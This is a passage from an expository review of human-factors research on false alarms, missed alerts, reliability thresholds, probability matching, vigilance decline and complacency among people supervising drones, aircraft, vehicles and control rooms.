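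Other experiments suggest that false alarms can be less harmful than misses. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and a cockpit display that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. Twelve pilots used an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events, and another twelve used one that made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with more false alarms tracked better (average error of 245 versus 274) and were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). They responded about a second later in some conditions, which may have helped because conflicts are easier to judge when the aircraft are closer. The researchers could not fully explain why the improvement was so large.

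Colcombe's doctoral dissertation, which Wickens supervised, reports the opposite effect on the other tasks. Aids with higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Dixon and colleagues got their clearest evidence of lost reliance by comparing a false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one, so the false alarms brought no benefit. Wickens and Colcombe compared two imperfect alerts, and the one with more false alarms also had fewer misses, which is the change a designer makes by lowering an alert's threshold. The drop in misses may free more of a pilot's attention for other work than the additional false alarms take up, at least while most alerts are still true, as about 70% were in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment.

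Overall, the evidence supports only half of the claim that compliance and reliance are independent. In three experiments, misses did not impair people's response to alerts, but false alarms slowed that response and often weakened reliance too. The 2026 drone study by Jackson and his co-authors found more reliance on an aid that gave false alarms than on one that missed conflicts, as Meyer's account predicts. The distinction is still useful to designers because each kind of error mainly affects one behaviour, but they should not assume that people will trust a system when it is silent just because it never misses.

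### The 70% rule

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon looked for the reliability at which an imperfect aid stops helping. They proposed a rule of thumb that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid.

A bad aid can make operators perform worse than they would with no aid, because they don't simply ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid even when they would perform better without it. Operators also spend time checking its alerts that they could have spent watching the gauges directly.

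The 70% figure is approximate. Wickens and colleagues use it in the eye-tracking study, but Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75%, and McCarley and Wickens put it at about 80%, although all three papers cite the same review. McCarley and Wickens call their estimate "far from an absolute value" and add that pilots' tolerance for errors seems to depend on the type of task and its priority.

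Whether an unreliable aid helps also depends on workload. In the eye-tracking experiment, aids that were 60% reliable were much worse than no aid while pilots were examining targets, as the rule predicts. During simple flying, the same aids more than halved the response time, and pilots detected every failure. The benefit also depends on how well people can do without the aid. Unaided pilots in that study caught 92% of failures, which left little room for improvement. Someone supervising twenty drones might benefit from an aid that would only distract the pilot of a single aircraft.

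The rule is least useful when faults are rare. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including its correct silences:

Reliability = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, half of the trials contained a failure, so hits and correct silences had equal weight. When a fault occurs on one check in 1,000, nearly all of the score comes from correct silences, as these examples show:

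| Detector | Checks with a fault | Reliability | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 75% of faults, sounds on 25% of safe checks | 1 in 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Catches 75% of faults, sounds on 25% of safe checks | 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 0.3% |
| Catches 99% of faults, sounds on 1% of safe checks | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 9% |
| Never sounds | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | No alerts |

The top two rows show the same detector, which passes the 70% test both times. Three-quarters of its alerts are true when faults are frequent, but when faults are rare, an operator would hear more than 300 false alarms for each true alert. A detector that never gives an alert gets the highest score, although it would be useless. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about how operators will respond to an aid from a manufacturer's claim that it is well over 70% reliable. Operators respond to the share of alerts that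 are true and to the chance that there is a fault when no alert sounds, and a buyer has to ask for those figures separately.

Failures in the simulators were far more frequent than in ordinary flying. Ten-leg missions in the 2002 version took 50 to 70 minutes, so if the 2005 flights were similar, a system failed every five to seven minutes. In the experiment with the drifting ball, failures averaged one a minute. The researchers made failures frequent because a test with one failure a week would take years, and because interviews with specialists on the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones had suggested that system failures were fairly common. As a result, even participants with a false-alarm-prone aid heard more true alerts than false ones.

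A real operator may hear hundreds or thousands of false alerts for each true one, but none of these experiments tested such a ratio. Wickens and Colcombe found a small cry-wolf effect and caution that it may grow when well under half of all alerts are true. That is plausible, but the experiments do not show how much it would grow, and some people keep responding even when most of their alerts are false.

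## Why do people stop responding, and when do they not?

A drone supervisor who has stopped opening the battery page when the battery warning chimes may no longer notice the chime, may no longer trust the monitor, or may have decided that checking isn't worth the time. In each case, a response log would show the same cry-wolf effect, a loss of compliance due to earlier false alarms. The remedies differ, though. A new chime might help a supervisor who no longer notices the old one, but not one who has learned that nine in ten warnings are false.

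### Three explanations

Sensory habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It would make a supervisor slower to notice a warning chime even if every earlier warning had been true, because it depends only on how many times the chime has sounded. A break or a different sound should restore the response.

If people stop responding because they have lost trust, their trust ratings should fall along with their responses. The distrust may also spread further than the evidence justifies. Ruskin and colleagues describe experiments in which people who saw one automated aid make errors quickly lost trust in the other aids in the same system, although those worked perfectly.

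Sensible discounting means that operators learn how often alerts are true and respond only when it is worthwhile. Suppose that responding to a true alert gains B and responding to a false one costs C. Responding then pays off on average when PPV × B is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, which is the same as:

PPV > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of responding to a true alert equals the loss from responding to a false one, an operator should respond only when more than half of the alerts are true. If the benefit is 99 times the loss, responding is worthwhile as long as more than 1% are true.

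Ignoring an alert isn't always justified, even when most alerts of that kind are false. If 1% of battery warnings are true and each check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor finds one failing battery for about every 33 minutes of checking. That time is well spent if it prevents a crash, unless the checks delay something more urgent.

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change | Habituation | Loss of trust | Sensible discounting |
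|---|---|---|---|
| Many alerts sound, nearly all of them true | Responses weaken | Responses hold up | Responses hold up |
| The alert gets a new sound but is no more accurate | Responses recover | Little change | Little change |
| The operator gets a quick way to check each alert | Little change | Some alerts still ignored until trust recovers | More checks and fewer ignored alerts |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person, and many experiments cannot separate them. In the drone simulations, for example, aids that gave more false alarms often gave more alerts in total, so participants faced more repetition and also had more reason to doubt the alerts.

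### Matching responses to the odds

People adjust their responses to the share of alerts that are true, but often not in the most sensible way. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and coordinated movement. Alarms sounded while they worked, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

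Probability matching is worse than a consistent choice when all alarms look alike and carry the same costs. The person cannot tell which alarms are true, so the ones they answer are no more likely to be true than the ones they ignore. If they answer a share r of the alarms, the share of their decisions that are right is:

r × PPV + (1 − r) × (1 − PPV)

This expression rises or falls steadily with r, so the best value of r is always 0 or 1, except when exactly half of the alarms are true and the choice makes no difference.

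| Alarms that are true | Best consistent choice | Right decisions with that choice | Right decisions with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore all | 90% | 82% |
| 25% | Ignore all | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | Answer all | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | Answer all | 90% | 82% |

In the table, a missed fault and a needless response count as equally bad. If a missed fault is ten times worse, the best choice changes, but matching is still a poor one. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and that a person loses one point for each needless response and ten for each missed fault. Answering every alarm loses 75 points, and ignoring them all loses 250. Matching, which here means answering a quarter of the alarms at random, loses about 206, mostly because the person misses about 19 of the 25 faults.

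Responding to only some alarms can make sense if some are more believable than others, or if responding is easier at some moments. Bliss and colleagues used alarms with three levels of urgency, and students may have skipped some alarms when the main task was hardest, so part of their matching may have been reasonable.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even when money is at stake and there are no patterns to find. Many of them rated the consistent strategy as better once they heard it described. People who matched also scored lower than consistent choosers on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people override a tempting wrong answer. Matching therefore seems to be an intuition that people can correct, and training might help operators do so.

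Group averages can make matching look more common than it is. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated chemical orders while an automated monitor marked containers of finished product with a red or green light. They decided whether to send each container back for rework, but couldn't check whether the light was right. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

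Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how accurate the lights were.

In the three groups where no more than half of the red lights were true alarms, the average response rate was close to the share of true alarms, as matching would predict, but individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and the other 16 fell in between. Most of those 16 answered more often than matching would predict, responding, for example, to 20% of alarms when 10% were true and to 66% when half were true. In the two groups with mostly true alarms, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every one.

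Of the 56 students, 35 followed a consistent strategy, compared with about one in ten in the earlier experiment. Practice and exact information about the odds may have helped. But the comparison is imperfect because Manzey and colleagues included groups in which 10% or 90% of alarms were true, and at those rates matching and a consistent strategy look much the same.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm showed an extreme cry-wolf effect, but this was a good strategy under the experiment's scoring when fewer than half of the alarms were true. It also left more time for other work, and students in the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms completed more chemical orders than the others. Real operators rarely face such even stakes, and ignoring alarms would be dangerous if one missed fault could destroy a vehicle.

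### When more false alarms do little harm

The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments performed better when the ratio of false alarms to misses rose from 1:1 to 4:1. They concluded that the pilots' compliance had still fallen, but their evidence is weak. Response times did not differ overall between the two experiments. Pilots with more false alarms responded more slowly when the tracking task was easy and, less certainly, when the alert had three levels. With a simple on-off alert, a separate analysis of response times suggested that compliance had risen.

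The delay appeared only in the easier version of this task, whereas in the drone simulation with eye tracking, false alarms did the most harm under high workload. One possible reason is that the traffic display was close to the tracking task, so checking it took only a short glance even when the pilot was busy.

Wickens and Colcombe defended a low alert threshold because misses did more harm than false alerts in their experiments. But most alerts were still true at the lower threshold because about half of the passing aircraft were on a conflict course, far more than in real airspace.

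They also tested whether pilots would do better if the alert indicated how certain it was. The three-level version added a middle warning for borderline cases, either an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic", which in theory would let pilots respond at once to the strongest alerts and postpone the others. The added level did not help overall and sometimes made performance worse. In the first experiment, average tracking error was 282 with three levels and 265 with two. In the second, the visual three-level alert slowed responses when tracking was difficult.

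The extra level may not have helped because the strongest alert was true about as often as the on-off alert. Based on the event counts, the strongest alert was true 81% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second, compared with 78% and 72% for the on-off alert. The middle alert was true about half the time. Pilots therefore had three levels to interpret but no better reason to act on the top one without checking. A graded alert might work better if its top level were true much more often.

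In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts at working air traffic control centres, rather than in a laboratory. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts caused a cry-wolf effect, controllers at the centres with the highest rates should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

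The same team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts, 47% of them false. It describes how the researchers used radar tracks from five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer together than the rules allow. Higher false-alert rates were not associated with more missed responses to true alerts, slower responses, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

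This is good evidence that experienced professionals can tolerate an alert that is wrong about half the time. But with only five facilities, a modest effect would be hard to detect, and the facilities may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The controllers were also watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert quickly and often didn't need it. A remote assistant who sees nothing until a request arrives doesn't already know the situation in this way.

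The overall response rate can be a misleading measure of alert fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, based on data from control centres and towers, reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 44% of conflict alerts and 61% of low-altitude warnings in the airspace around airports needed no action. A controller who ignores these alerts and acts on the rest has a low response rate but no alert fatigue. To detect fatigue, researchers need to look separately at the alerts that called for action.

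False-alert rates can be far higher than those at the five facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. Controllers there have much more reason to discount an alert, and the 2009 findings cannot show whether they would still respond promptly.

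### False alarms and alerts with a visible cause

Drivers respond very differently to an unhelpful alert depending on whether they can see what triggered it. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) had 64 people drive a simulator for about 27 minutes. Each driver met 12 harmless events, such as a parking car straightening up, and four dangerous versions of the same events spread through the drive. At the end, a car suddenly pulled out.

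The drivers were split into four groups of 16. One group had no collision warning, and another had a system that warned only of the five dangerous events. The other two groups received the same five warnings plus 12 unhelpful ones, so 29% of their alerts were true. For one of these groups, the extra alerts were false alarms that sounded at apparently random moments. For the other, they were nuisance alerts that accompanied the harmless events. (Lees and Lee call these "unnecessary alarms".)

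| | False alarms | Nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers braked after the unhelpful alert | 35% of the time | 82% of the time |
| Average reduction in speed | 0.23 m/s (under 1 km/h) | 3.35 m/s (12 km/h) |
| Trust in the system afterwards, out of 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Drivers have reason to slow down when a car edges into the lane, with or without an alert, which accounts for part of the difference in braking. But drivers who received nuisance alerts at these harmless events braked more often than drivers who received no alert.

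The more important test was the four dangerous events, in which everyone with a system got a true warning. Drivers who had received nuisance alerts braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less than drivers with the accurate system and swerved more often, much like drivers with no warning. The system prone to false alarms still helped distracted drivers, who lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers without a system.

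The two groups may have differed because drivers with nuisance alerts could learn what the system was reacting to and use the road to judge each warning, whereas drivers with false alarms had nothing to learn from. The trust scores fit this explanation, but drivers gave them after the drive, so it is unclear whether trust changed their behaviour or the other way round. Neither habituation nor the share of true alerts alone can explain the difference, because both groups heard the same sound 17 times and 29% of the alerts were true in each.

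In the final event, when the parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of warning system made no significant difference to braking, steering or reaction time. The event may have developed too fast for past alerts to matter, or one event per driver may have been too little data. Collisions were rare in every group. The results are also weak evidence of how nuisance alerts affect drivers over months. Lees and Lee note that frequent nuisance alerts may annoy drivers, and their participants received alerts much more often than drivers in a field test they cite, where there was about one warning per 100 miles.

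### How many false alarms does it take?

A few false alarms do not always reduce trust. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, studied 59 people who played Tetris in a simulated self-driving car. Each drive included eight situations for a takeover request, such as a deer or a construction zone ahead. For one group, all eight requests were true. For another, the second, third, fifth and sixth were false alarms. For the last group, the car gave no request on those four occasions, although the hazards were real.

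Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The averages were 7.97 with only true requests, 7.70 with four false alarms, and 5.60 with four misses. The drop with false alarms was not statistically significant, but misses clearly reduced trust.

The result seems to conflict with the low trust that Lees and Lee found after false alarms. But in the takeover study, half of the requests were true, compared with 29% of the warnings in Lees and Lee's study, and the researchers had told drivers that false alarms could happen. A false takeover request also does little harm to someone playing a game, while a missed hazard can cause a crash. Ayoub and colleagues did not report response times for each group, so drivers may have become slower to take over even though their trust held up.

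A more recent experiment measured behaviour instead of trust and found a large effect after one false alarm. In Weibull, Norell and colleagues' *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026), 80 people drove on a simulated motorway and received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Each alert was a request to make way and lasted about 18 seconds. Half of the drivers received a true alert, then a false one, then another true one. The other half received the false alert first, followed by two true ones. The researchers had not told the drivers about the alerts in advance. They measured how many seconds each driver delayed the emergency vehicle.

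| Order of alerts | Delay at the first true alert | Delay at the second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.58 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.45 s | 3.95 s |

Drivers whose first alert had been false delayed the first real emergency vehicle by almost seven seconds more than drivers who had not yet had a false alarm. By the third alert, when everyone had received one true and one false alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Spoken alerts led to shorter delays than written ones (3.4 seconds versus 5.4), but the effect of whether the true or false alert came first did not differ significantly between them.

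The pattern fits discounting better than habituation. A single alert is hardly enough for people to get used to a sound, and drivers with the same record of true and false alerts behaved similarly regardless of the order. Weibull and colleagues suggest that the proportion of false alarms matters more than their order, and that drivers cope well with a false alarm if they have already had a true one. The second suggestion is less certain, because average delay in the group that started with a true alert rose from 1.58 to 3.6 seconds after the false one. The rise was not statistically significant, but the study had no group with only true alerts for comparison.

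### What makes the cry-wolf effect more likely

Feedback can change how people use alerts without changing how much they say they trust them. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 participants an aid whose cues were right either 90% or 70% of the time. Everyone received feedback in training, but only half continued to learn after each decision in the main task whether they had been right. With the better aid, feedback raised compliance from 0.8 to 1.1 and reliance from 0.6 to 1.2, while average trust was almost the same (3.3 and 3.4 out of 5). Trust after training predicted later reliance but not compliance.

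This counts against loss of trust as a full explanation of why people ignore alerts, although a single question on a five-point scale could miss small changes in trust. Feedback is useful only if the alerts are worth following. With the better aid, feedback raised participants' sensitivity (d′) from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the 2.6 the aid could achieve alone. With the poorer aid, sensitivity was 1.6 with or without feedback, below the 1.8 people achieved unaided. Many operators of automated vehicles get feedback only if they investigate an alert. A supervisor who dismisses a battery warning and sees the drone land safely may conclude that the warning was false, even if the battery was close to failing.

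Access to the raw data seems to matter even more. After their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check an alarm against the underlying readings, though checking took time away from another task. Participants became much less likely to ignore alarms. This is what we would expect if people discount alarms sensibly, since checking lets them decide based on evidence rather than odds. It is also evidence against habituation, because the participants evidently still noticed the alarms.

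Schuler's (2024) meta-analysis of earlier experiments, in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, similarly found that people more often followed alerts without checking as the share of true alerts rose, and checked more as it fell. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 participants did a tracking task while an aid helped them look for threats in images. The participants adjusted their behaviour from trial to trial and moved closer to the best possible balance between following the aid, ignoring it and checking for themselves.

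The effort of checking an alarm may matter less than the other work that the check interrupts. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made checks more laborious, and people still ignored far fewer alarms than when they could not check at all. In the fourth, they gave participants an additional task, and this did change how people responded. Ruskin and colleagues likewise consider the cry-wolf effect a particular problem under high workload, when operators have no time to judge whether an aid is reliable and may abandon it.

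Being busy can also make people depend on a poor alert. In *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, Maltz and Shinar tested 43 people who did a visual task while driving a simulator. They still left a larger gap to the car ahead in response to alarms from a less reliable system, while the more reliable systems led them to rely too much on the warnings. A driver who is looking away from the road has few other sources of information, and leaving a larger gap takes little effort. False alarms are much more disruptive for a drone supervisor who must stop monitoring one aircraft to check another.

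The cry-wolf effect is therefore most likely when most alerts are false, the operator cannot see what triggered them, and checking means leaving urgent work. A supervisor of twenty drones is at high risk of this effect if a battery warning consists only of a chime and a red icon. If the warning also showed the recent voltage and temperature, the supervisor could recognise a cold battery without opening another page.

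These experiments don't rule out habituation over longer periods, because they lasted only minutes or hours and some included only a handful of alerts. A supervisor may hear the same chime thousands of times in a year. Control room managers could test for habituation by changing an alert's sound but not its accuracy. If responses to true alerts sped up after the change and then slowed again over the following weeks, habituation would be a likely cause.

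## What happens to attention when alerts are rare?

A supervisor whose battery monitor sounds once a month has little chance to get used to the chime. The difficulty is staying attentive through hours with no alerts to respond to, because the supervisor must still notice any failure the monitor misses and be ready to act when it sounds.

### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch over a radar screen. His participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

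*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's participants. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

People can miss more signals over time for several reasons. Suppose a supervisor who reads battery gauges unaided at first spots 80% of failing batteries and wrongly reports 5% of healthy ones as failing. An hour later, the supervisor spots only 67% of failing batteries. The table uses the earlier formulas to calculate sensitivity (d′) and cut-off (c) for three possible causes.

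| | Failing batteries spotted | Healthy batteries reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| The supervisor tells good from bad less well | 67% | 11% | 1.68 | 0.40 |
| The supervisor wants stronger evidence | 67% | 2% | 2.49 | 0.81 |
| The supervisor looks away 16% of the time | 67% | 4% | 2.17 | 0.64 |

Looking away resembles a mixture of the other two causes, reduced sensitivity and a demand for stronger evidence, although the supervisor's judgement has not changed. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which cause matters most. According to *The vigilance decrement*, early studies mostly found that people came to want stronger evidence, while a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in most of them. Researchers recently reanalysed a large set of results with a method that allowed for lapses of attention,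 and found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

Wanting stronger evidence can be a reasonable adjustment to rare signals. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people at first overestimate how often signals will occur, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. This is a form of the probability matching that students showed with unreliable alarms.

Most of these experiments used faint or brief signals with no alarm to announce them. A loud chime is much harder to miss, even for someone daydreaming. The vigilance decrement is therefore more likely to make supervisors miss a fault that triggers no alert than to make them miss an alert.

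### Too little stimulation or too much effort?

One explanation for the decrement is that watching is dull, so people become less alert and their minds drift. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) cite estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something other than their task. They also describe a flight-simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when the pilots did not interact with the system.

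The rival explanation, resource theory, is that watching is hard mental work and uses up attention faster than it can recover. People often report high workload and stress after vigilance tasks, and their performance tends to decline more when the signals are hard to detect. In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, Helton and Warm (2008) asked participants after a task how energetic they had felt and how much they had thought about other things. Off-task thoughts were related to overall performance but not to its decline over time, whereas energy was related to both. They took this as support for resource theory. But boredom could also explain low energy, and a questionnaire given afterward cannot show when people's minds began to wander.

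The two explanations lead to different advice, since an under-stimulated supervisor needs more to do and an exhausted one needs rest. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) compared a quiet task with a busy one in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*. In a US Army drone simulator, 22 soldiers watched a map and pressed keys when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. They spent two hours with 4 events a minute and two hours with 19, separated by a 15-minute break.

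At the low event rate, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, then to roughly 80%, where it stayed. At the high rate, it averaged about 91%, with no significant decline. Accuracy fell more in the quieter task, which is the opposite of what should happen if events simply used up attention.

The comparison is less certain than these figures suggest. An analysis that combined both rates found no significant effect on accuracy, and in a second session the soldiers' accuracy declined at the high rate too. The speed results are unusable because the report describes responses as slower at the low rate but gives averages that show the opposite.

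More events also gave the soldiers more to do, whereas a faster stream in many vigilance experiments mostly adds events that people should ignore. In a two-hour radar simulation, 48 men received the same number of signals. Those who monitored 16 targets became slower to notice the signals, while those who monitored 4 or 8 did not. Extra activity may therefore help a supervisor stay alert, even though having more gauges to scan is tiring.

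### When an aid recommends the answer

Many supervisors check what software recommends instead of searching unaided. In one simulation, 131 psychology students supervised four drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked what it identified as enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student confirmed or changed the recommendation. In the easier task, the software recommended an answer for how many green diamonds were on a map. The recommendations were right 87% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

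On the tank task, students with the less reliable aid kept up their accuracy for about 45 minutes, got worse for the next hour, and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller and briefer with the more reliable aid. Accuracy on the diamond task wavered in the first hour but showed little lasting decline.

The researchers suggested that light work had slowly drained the students' attention. That doesn't easily explain the late recovery, because the students had no rest before it. They probably had effort in reserve and used it once they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. They had also begun to leave more tasks untouched after 45 minutes, whichever aid they had, which suggests a loss of motivation.

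On the tank task, students accepted fewer of the aid's recommendations as time went on, especially with the less reliable aid. The researchers had predicted that tired students would accept more to save effort. Students began by agreeing with the aid more often than it was right and ended by agreeing less often.

One proposed explanation is that judging the aid was an extra task that students dropped as they tired. Students may also have been learning how often the aid was wrong, which would explain why the fall was larger with the less accurate aid. The overall trend is more reliable than any single dip, because each student saw only seven to nine images of each type every 15 minutes and the aid's accuracy varied slightly between periods.

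Lack of sleep did not have this effect on trained military personnel. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. An aid circled possible targets but missed some and circled some harmless objects. Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed sessions at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

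| | Rested, no aid | Rested, with aid | After midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Trust in the aid, out of 7 | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The aid did not help rested participants find more targets. Tired participants found as many targets as rested ones and kept accepting about 80% of the aid's correct cues, even though they trusted it less. However, their average confidence in their false reports rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate an object.

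The aid may not explain the steady performance. Nobody worked without it when tired, and Smith and colleagues had found in earlier research that performance also held up without an aid. Practice may also have kept performance steady. Repeated use of an imperfect aid could have lowered trust even without fatigue. Each set of images also contained ten targets, whereas real operators may search an entire set and find none.

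### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied much quieter work. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, they ran four-hour simulations in which the system needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, participants supervised four drones, chose areas for them to search and labelled the targets they found. They could also check their phones, read or get a snack.

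Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of it. The second-best performer scored only 1% lower and regularly switched between the simulation and other activities. Cummings and colleagues report that this person was distracted for almost a third of the session, though a later paper from the same laboratory reports about 45%.

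The MIT thesis *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles* found that more directed attention predicted better performance. The best performer was distracted only about 10% of the time. MIT News therefore went further than the evidence when it reported that operators performed better "with a little distraction". Some people evidently looked away without doing much worse, perhaps because they looked back often enough. The experiment did not assign people to different patterns of attention, so it cannot show that switching attention back and forth caused the good scores.

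Participants also made work for themselves. The simulation required their input about 5% of the time, but their utilisation, the share of time they spent working, was 11%. The extra work may be a harmless way to stay alert, or it may interfere with automation that was working well.

### Why reliable automation reduces checking

Complacency is, in effect, relying too much on the absence of alerts. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that complacency can lead people to miss the automation's failures or respond to them late.

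Gouraud and colleagues credit Raja Parasuraman with leading the first experiment to show that people can become worse at detecting faults when automation takes over the monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation detected over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. When automation monitored the engines while participants steered and managed fuel, they detected a much smaller share of the faults it missed. The effect disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

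Merritt and colleagues write that complacency was greatest when the automation's reliability was high and constant. In other research, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Putting the automated display in the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, because people can look at a gauge while thinking about something else.

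Checking less often may be a sensible use of a supervisor's time. Suppose a drone's battery fails once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor catches 99% of failures. An unannounced failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, so a supervisor who looked at the battery page every five minutes would look 1.2 million times for each unannounced failure. Few managers would want supervisors to check that often, but managers who accept less checking should assume that nobody will catch the 1% of failures the monitor misses in time.

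Complacency can also slow the response to a real alert. A supervisor may hear the alert at once but need longer to work out where the drone is, what it was doing and which landing sites are within reach. Gouraud and colleagues cite research in which air traffic controllers who had only watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts and slower to answer questions about the situation.

The evidence on rare alerts is indirect. In the earlier eye-tracking experiment, pilots with a perfect aid responded faster than anyone else, but their alerts came every few minutes and they only had to report the failure. A supervisor who must choose a landing site after a month without an alert has a harder task.

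### Can artificial events hold attention?

If attention fades because nothing happens, managers could insert practice faults, sound chimes at intervals or give supervisors a second task.

The MIT laboratory tested chimes as a way to counter boredom in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students each supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes followed a fixed schedule, unlike reminders triggered by a driver's inattention. Their frequency rose and fell in a cycle modelled on the second-best performer in the earlier study.

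The chimes had no overall benefit. Average scores were slightly lower with them, though the difference was not significant. The chimes were reminders to pay attention, and some students were confused to hear them while already working. These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little distraction to reduce.

The most distracted student paid more attention when the chimes were more frequent. He scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them, which the researchers took as a sign that chimes might help distracted people. But his score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so lack of practice may explain the difference, and one person is too few to show whether chimes help distracted people.

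In the second session, Kelley and colleagues gave some soldiers the added task of keeping the drone's camera on a target. Others received a short exposure to bright light beforehand, and a control group received neither. The study found no statistically reliable differences between the groups, but with two groups of five and one of ten, it could have missed a useful effect.

In another drone simulation, the vigilance decrement disappeared when participants could use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected. Having something meaningful to do may help more than a sound that only prompts people to pay attention.

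Practice events can do harm if they use the same alert as real faults, because they lower the share of alerts that are true. Suppose a battery monitor gives ten true warnings and ten false ones in a month, so half are true. If managers add 80 practice warnings, only 10% are true. A practice warning is a false alarm unless the supervisor can tell it is a test, in which case it no longer tests how they respond to a real warning. Managers could reward supervisors for answering every practice warning, but each one would still interrupt other work.

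Inserting artificial targets into camera images avoids this problem if no alert accompanies them. The software can reveal that a target was artificial as soon as the operator reports it. Adding artificial targets makes targets more common, which should make the operator more willing to report them. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials. When targets were more common, people found a larger share of them but also made more false reports.

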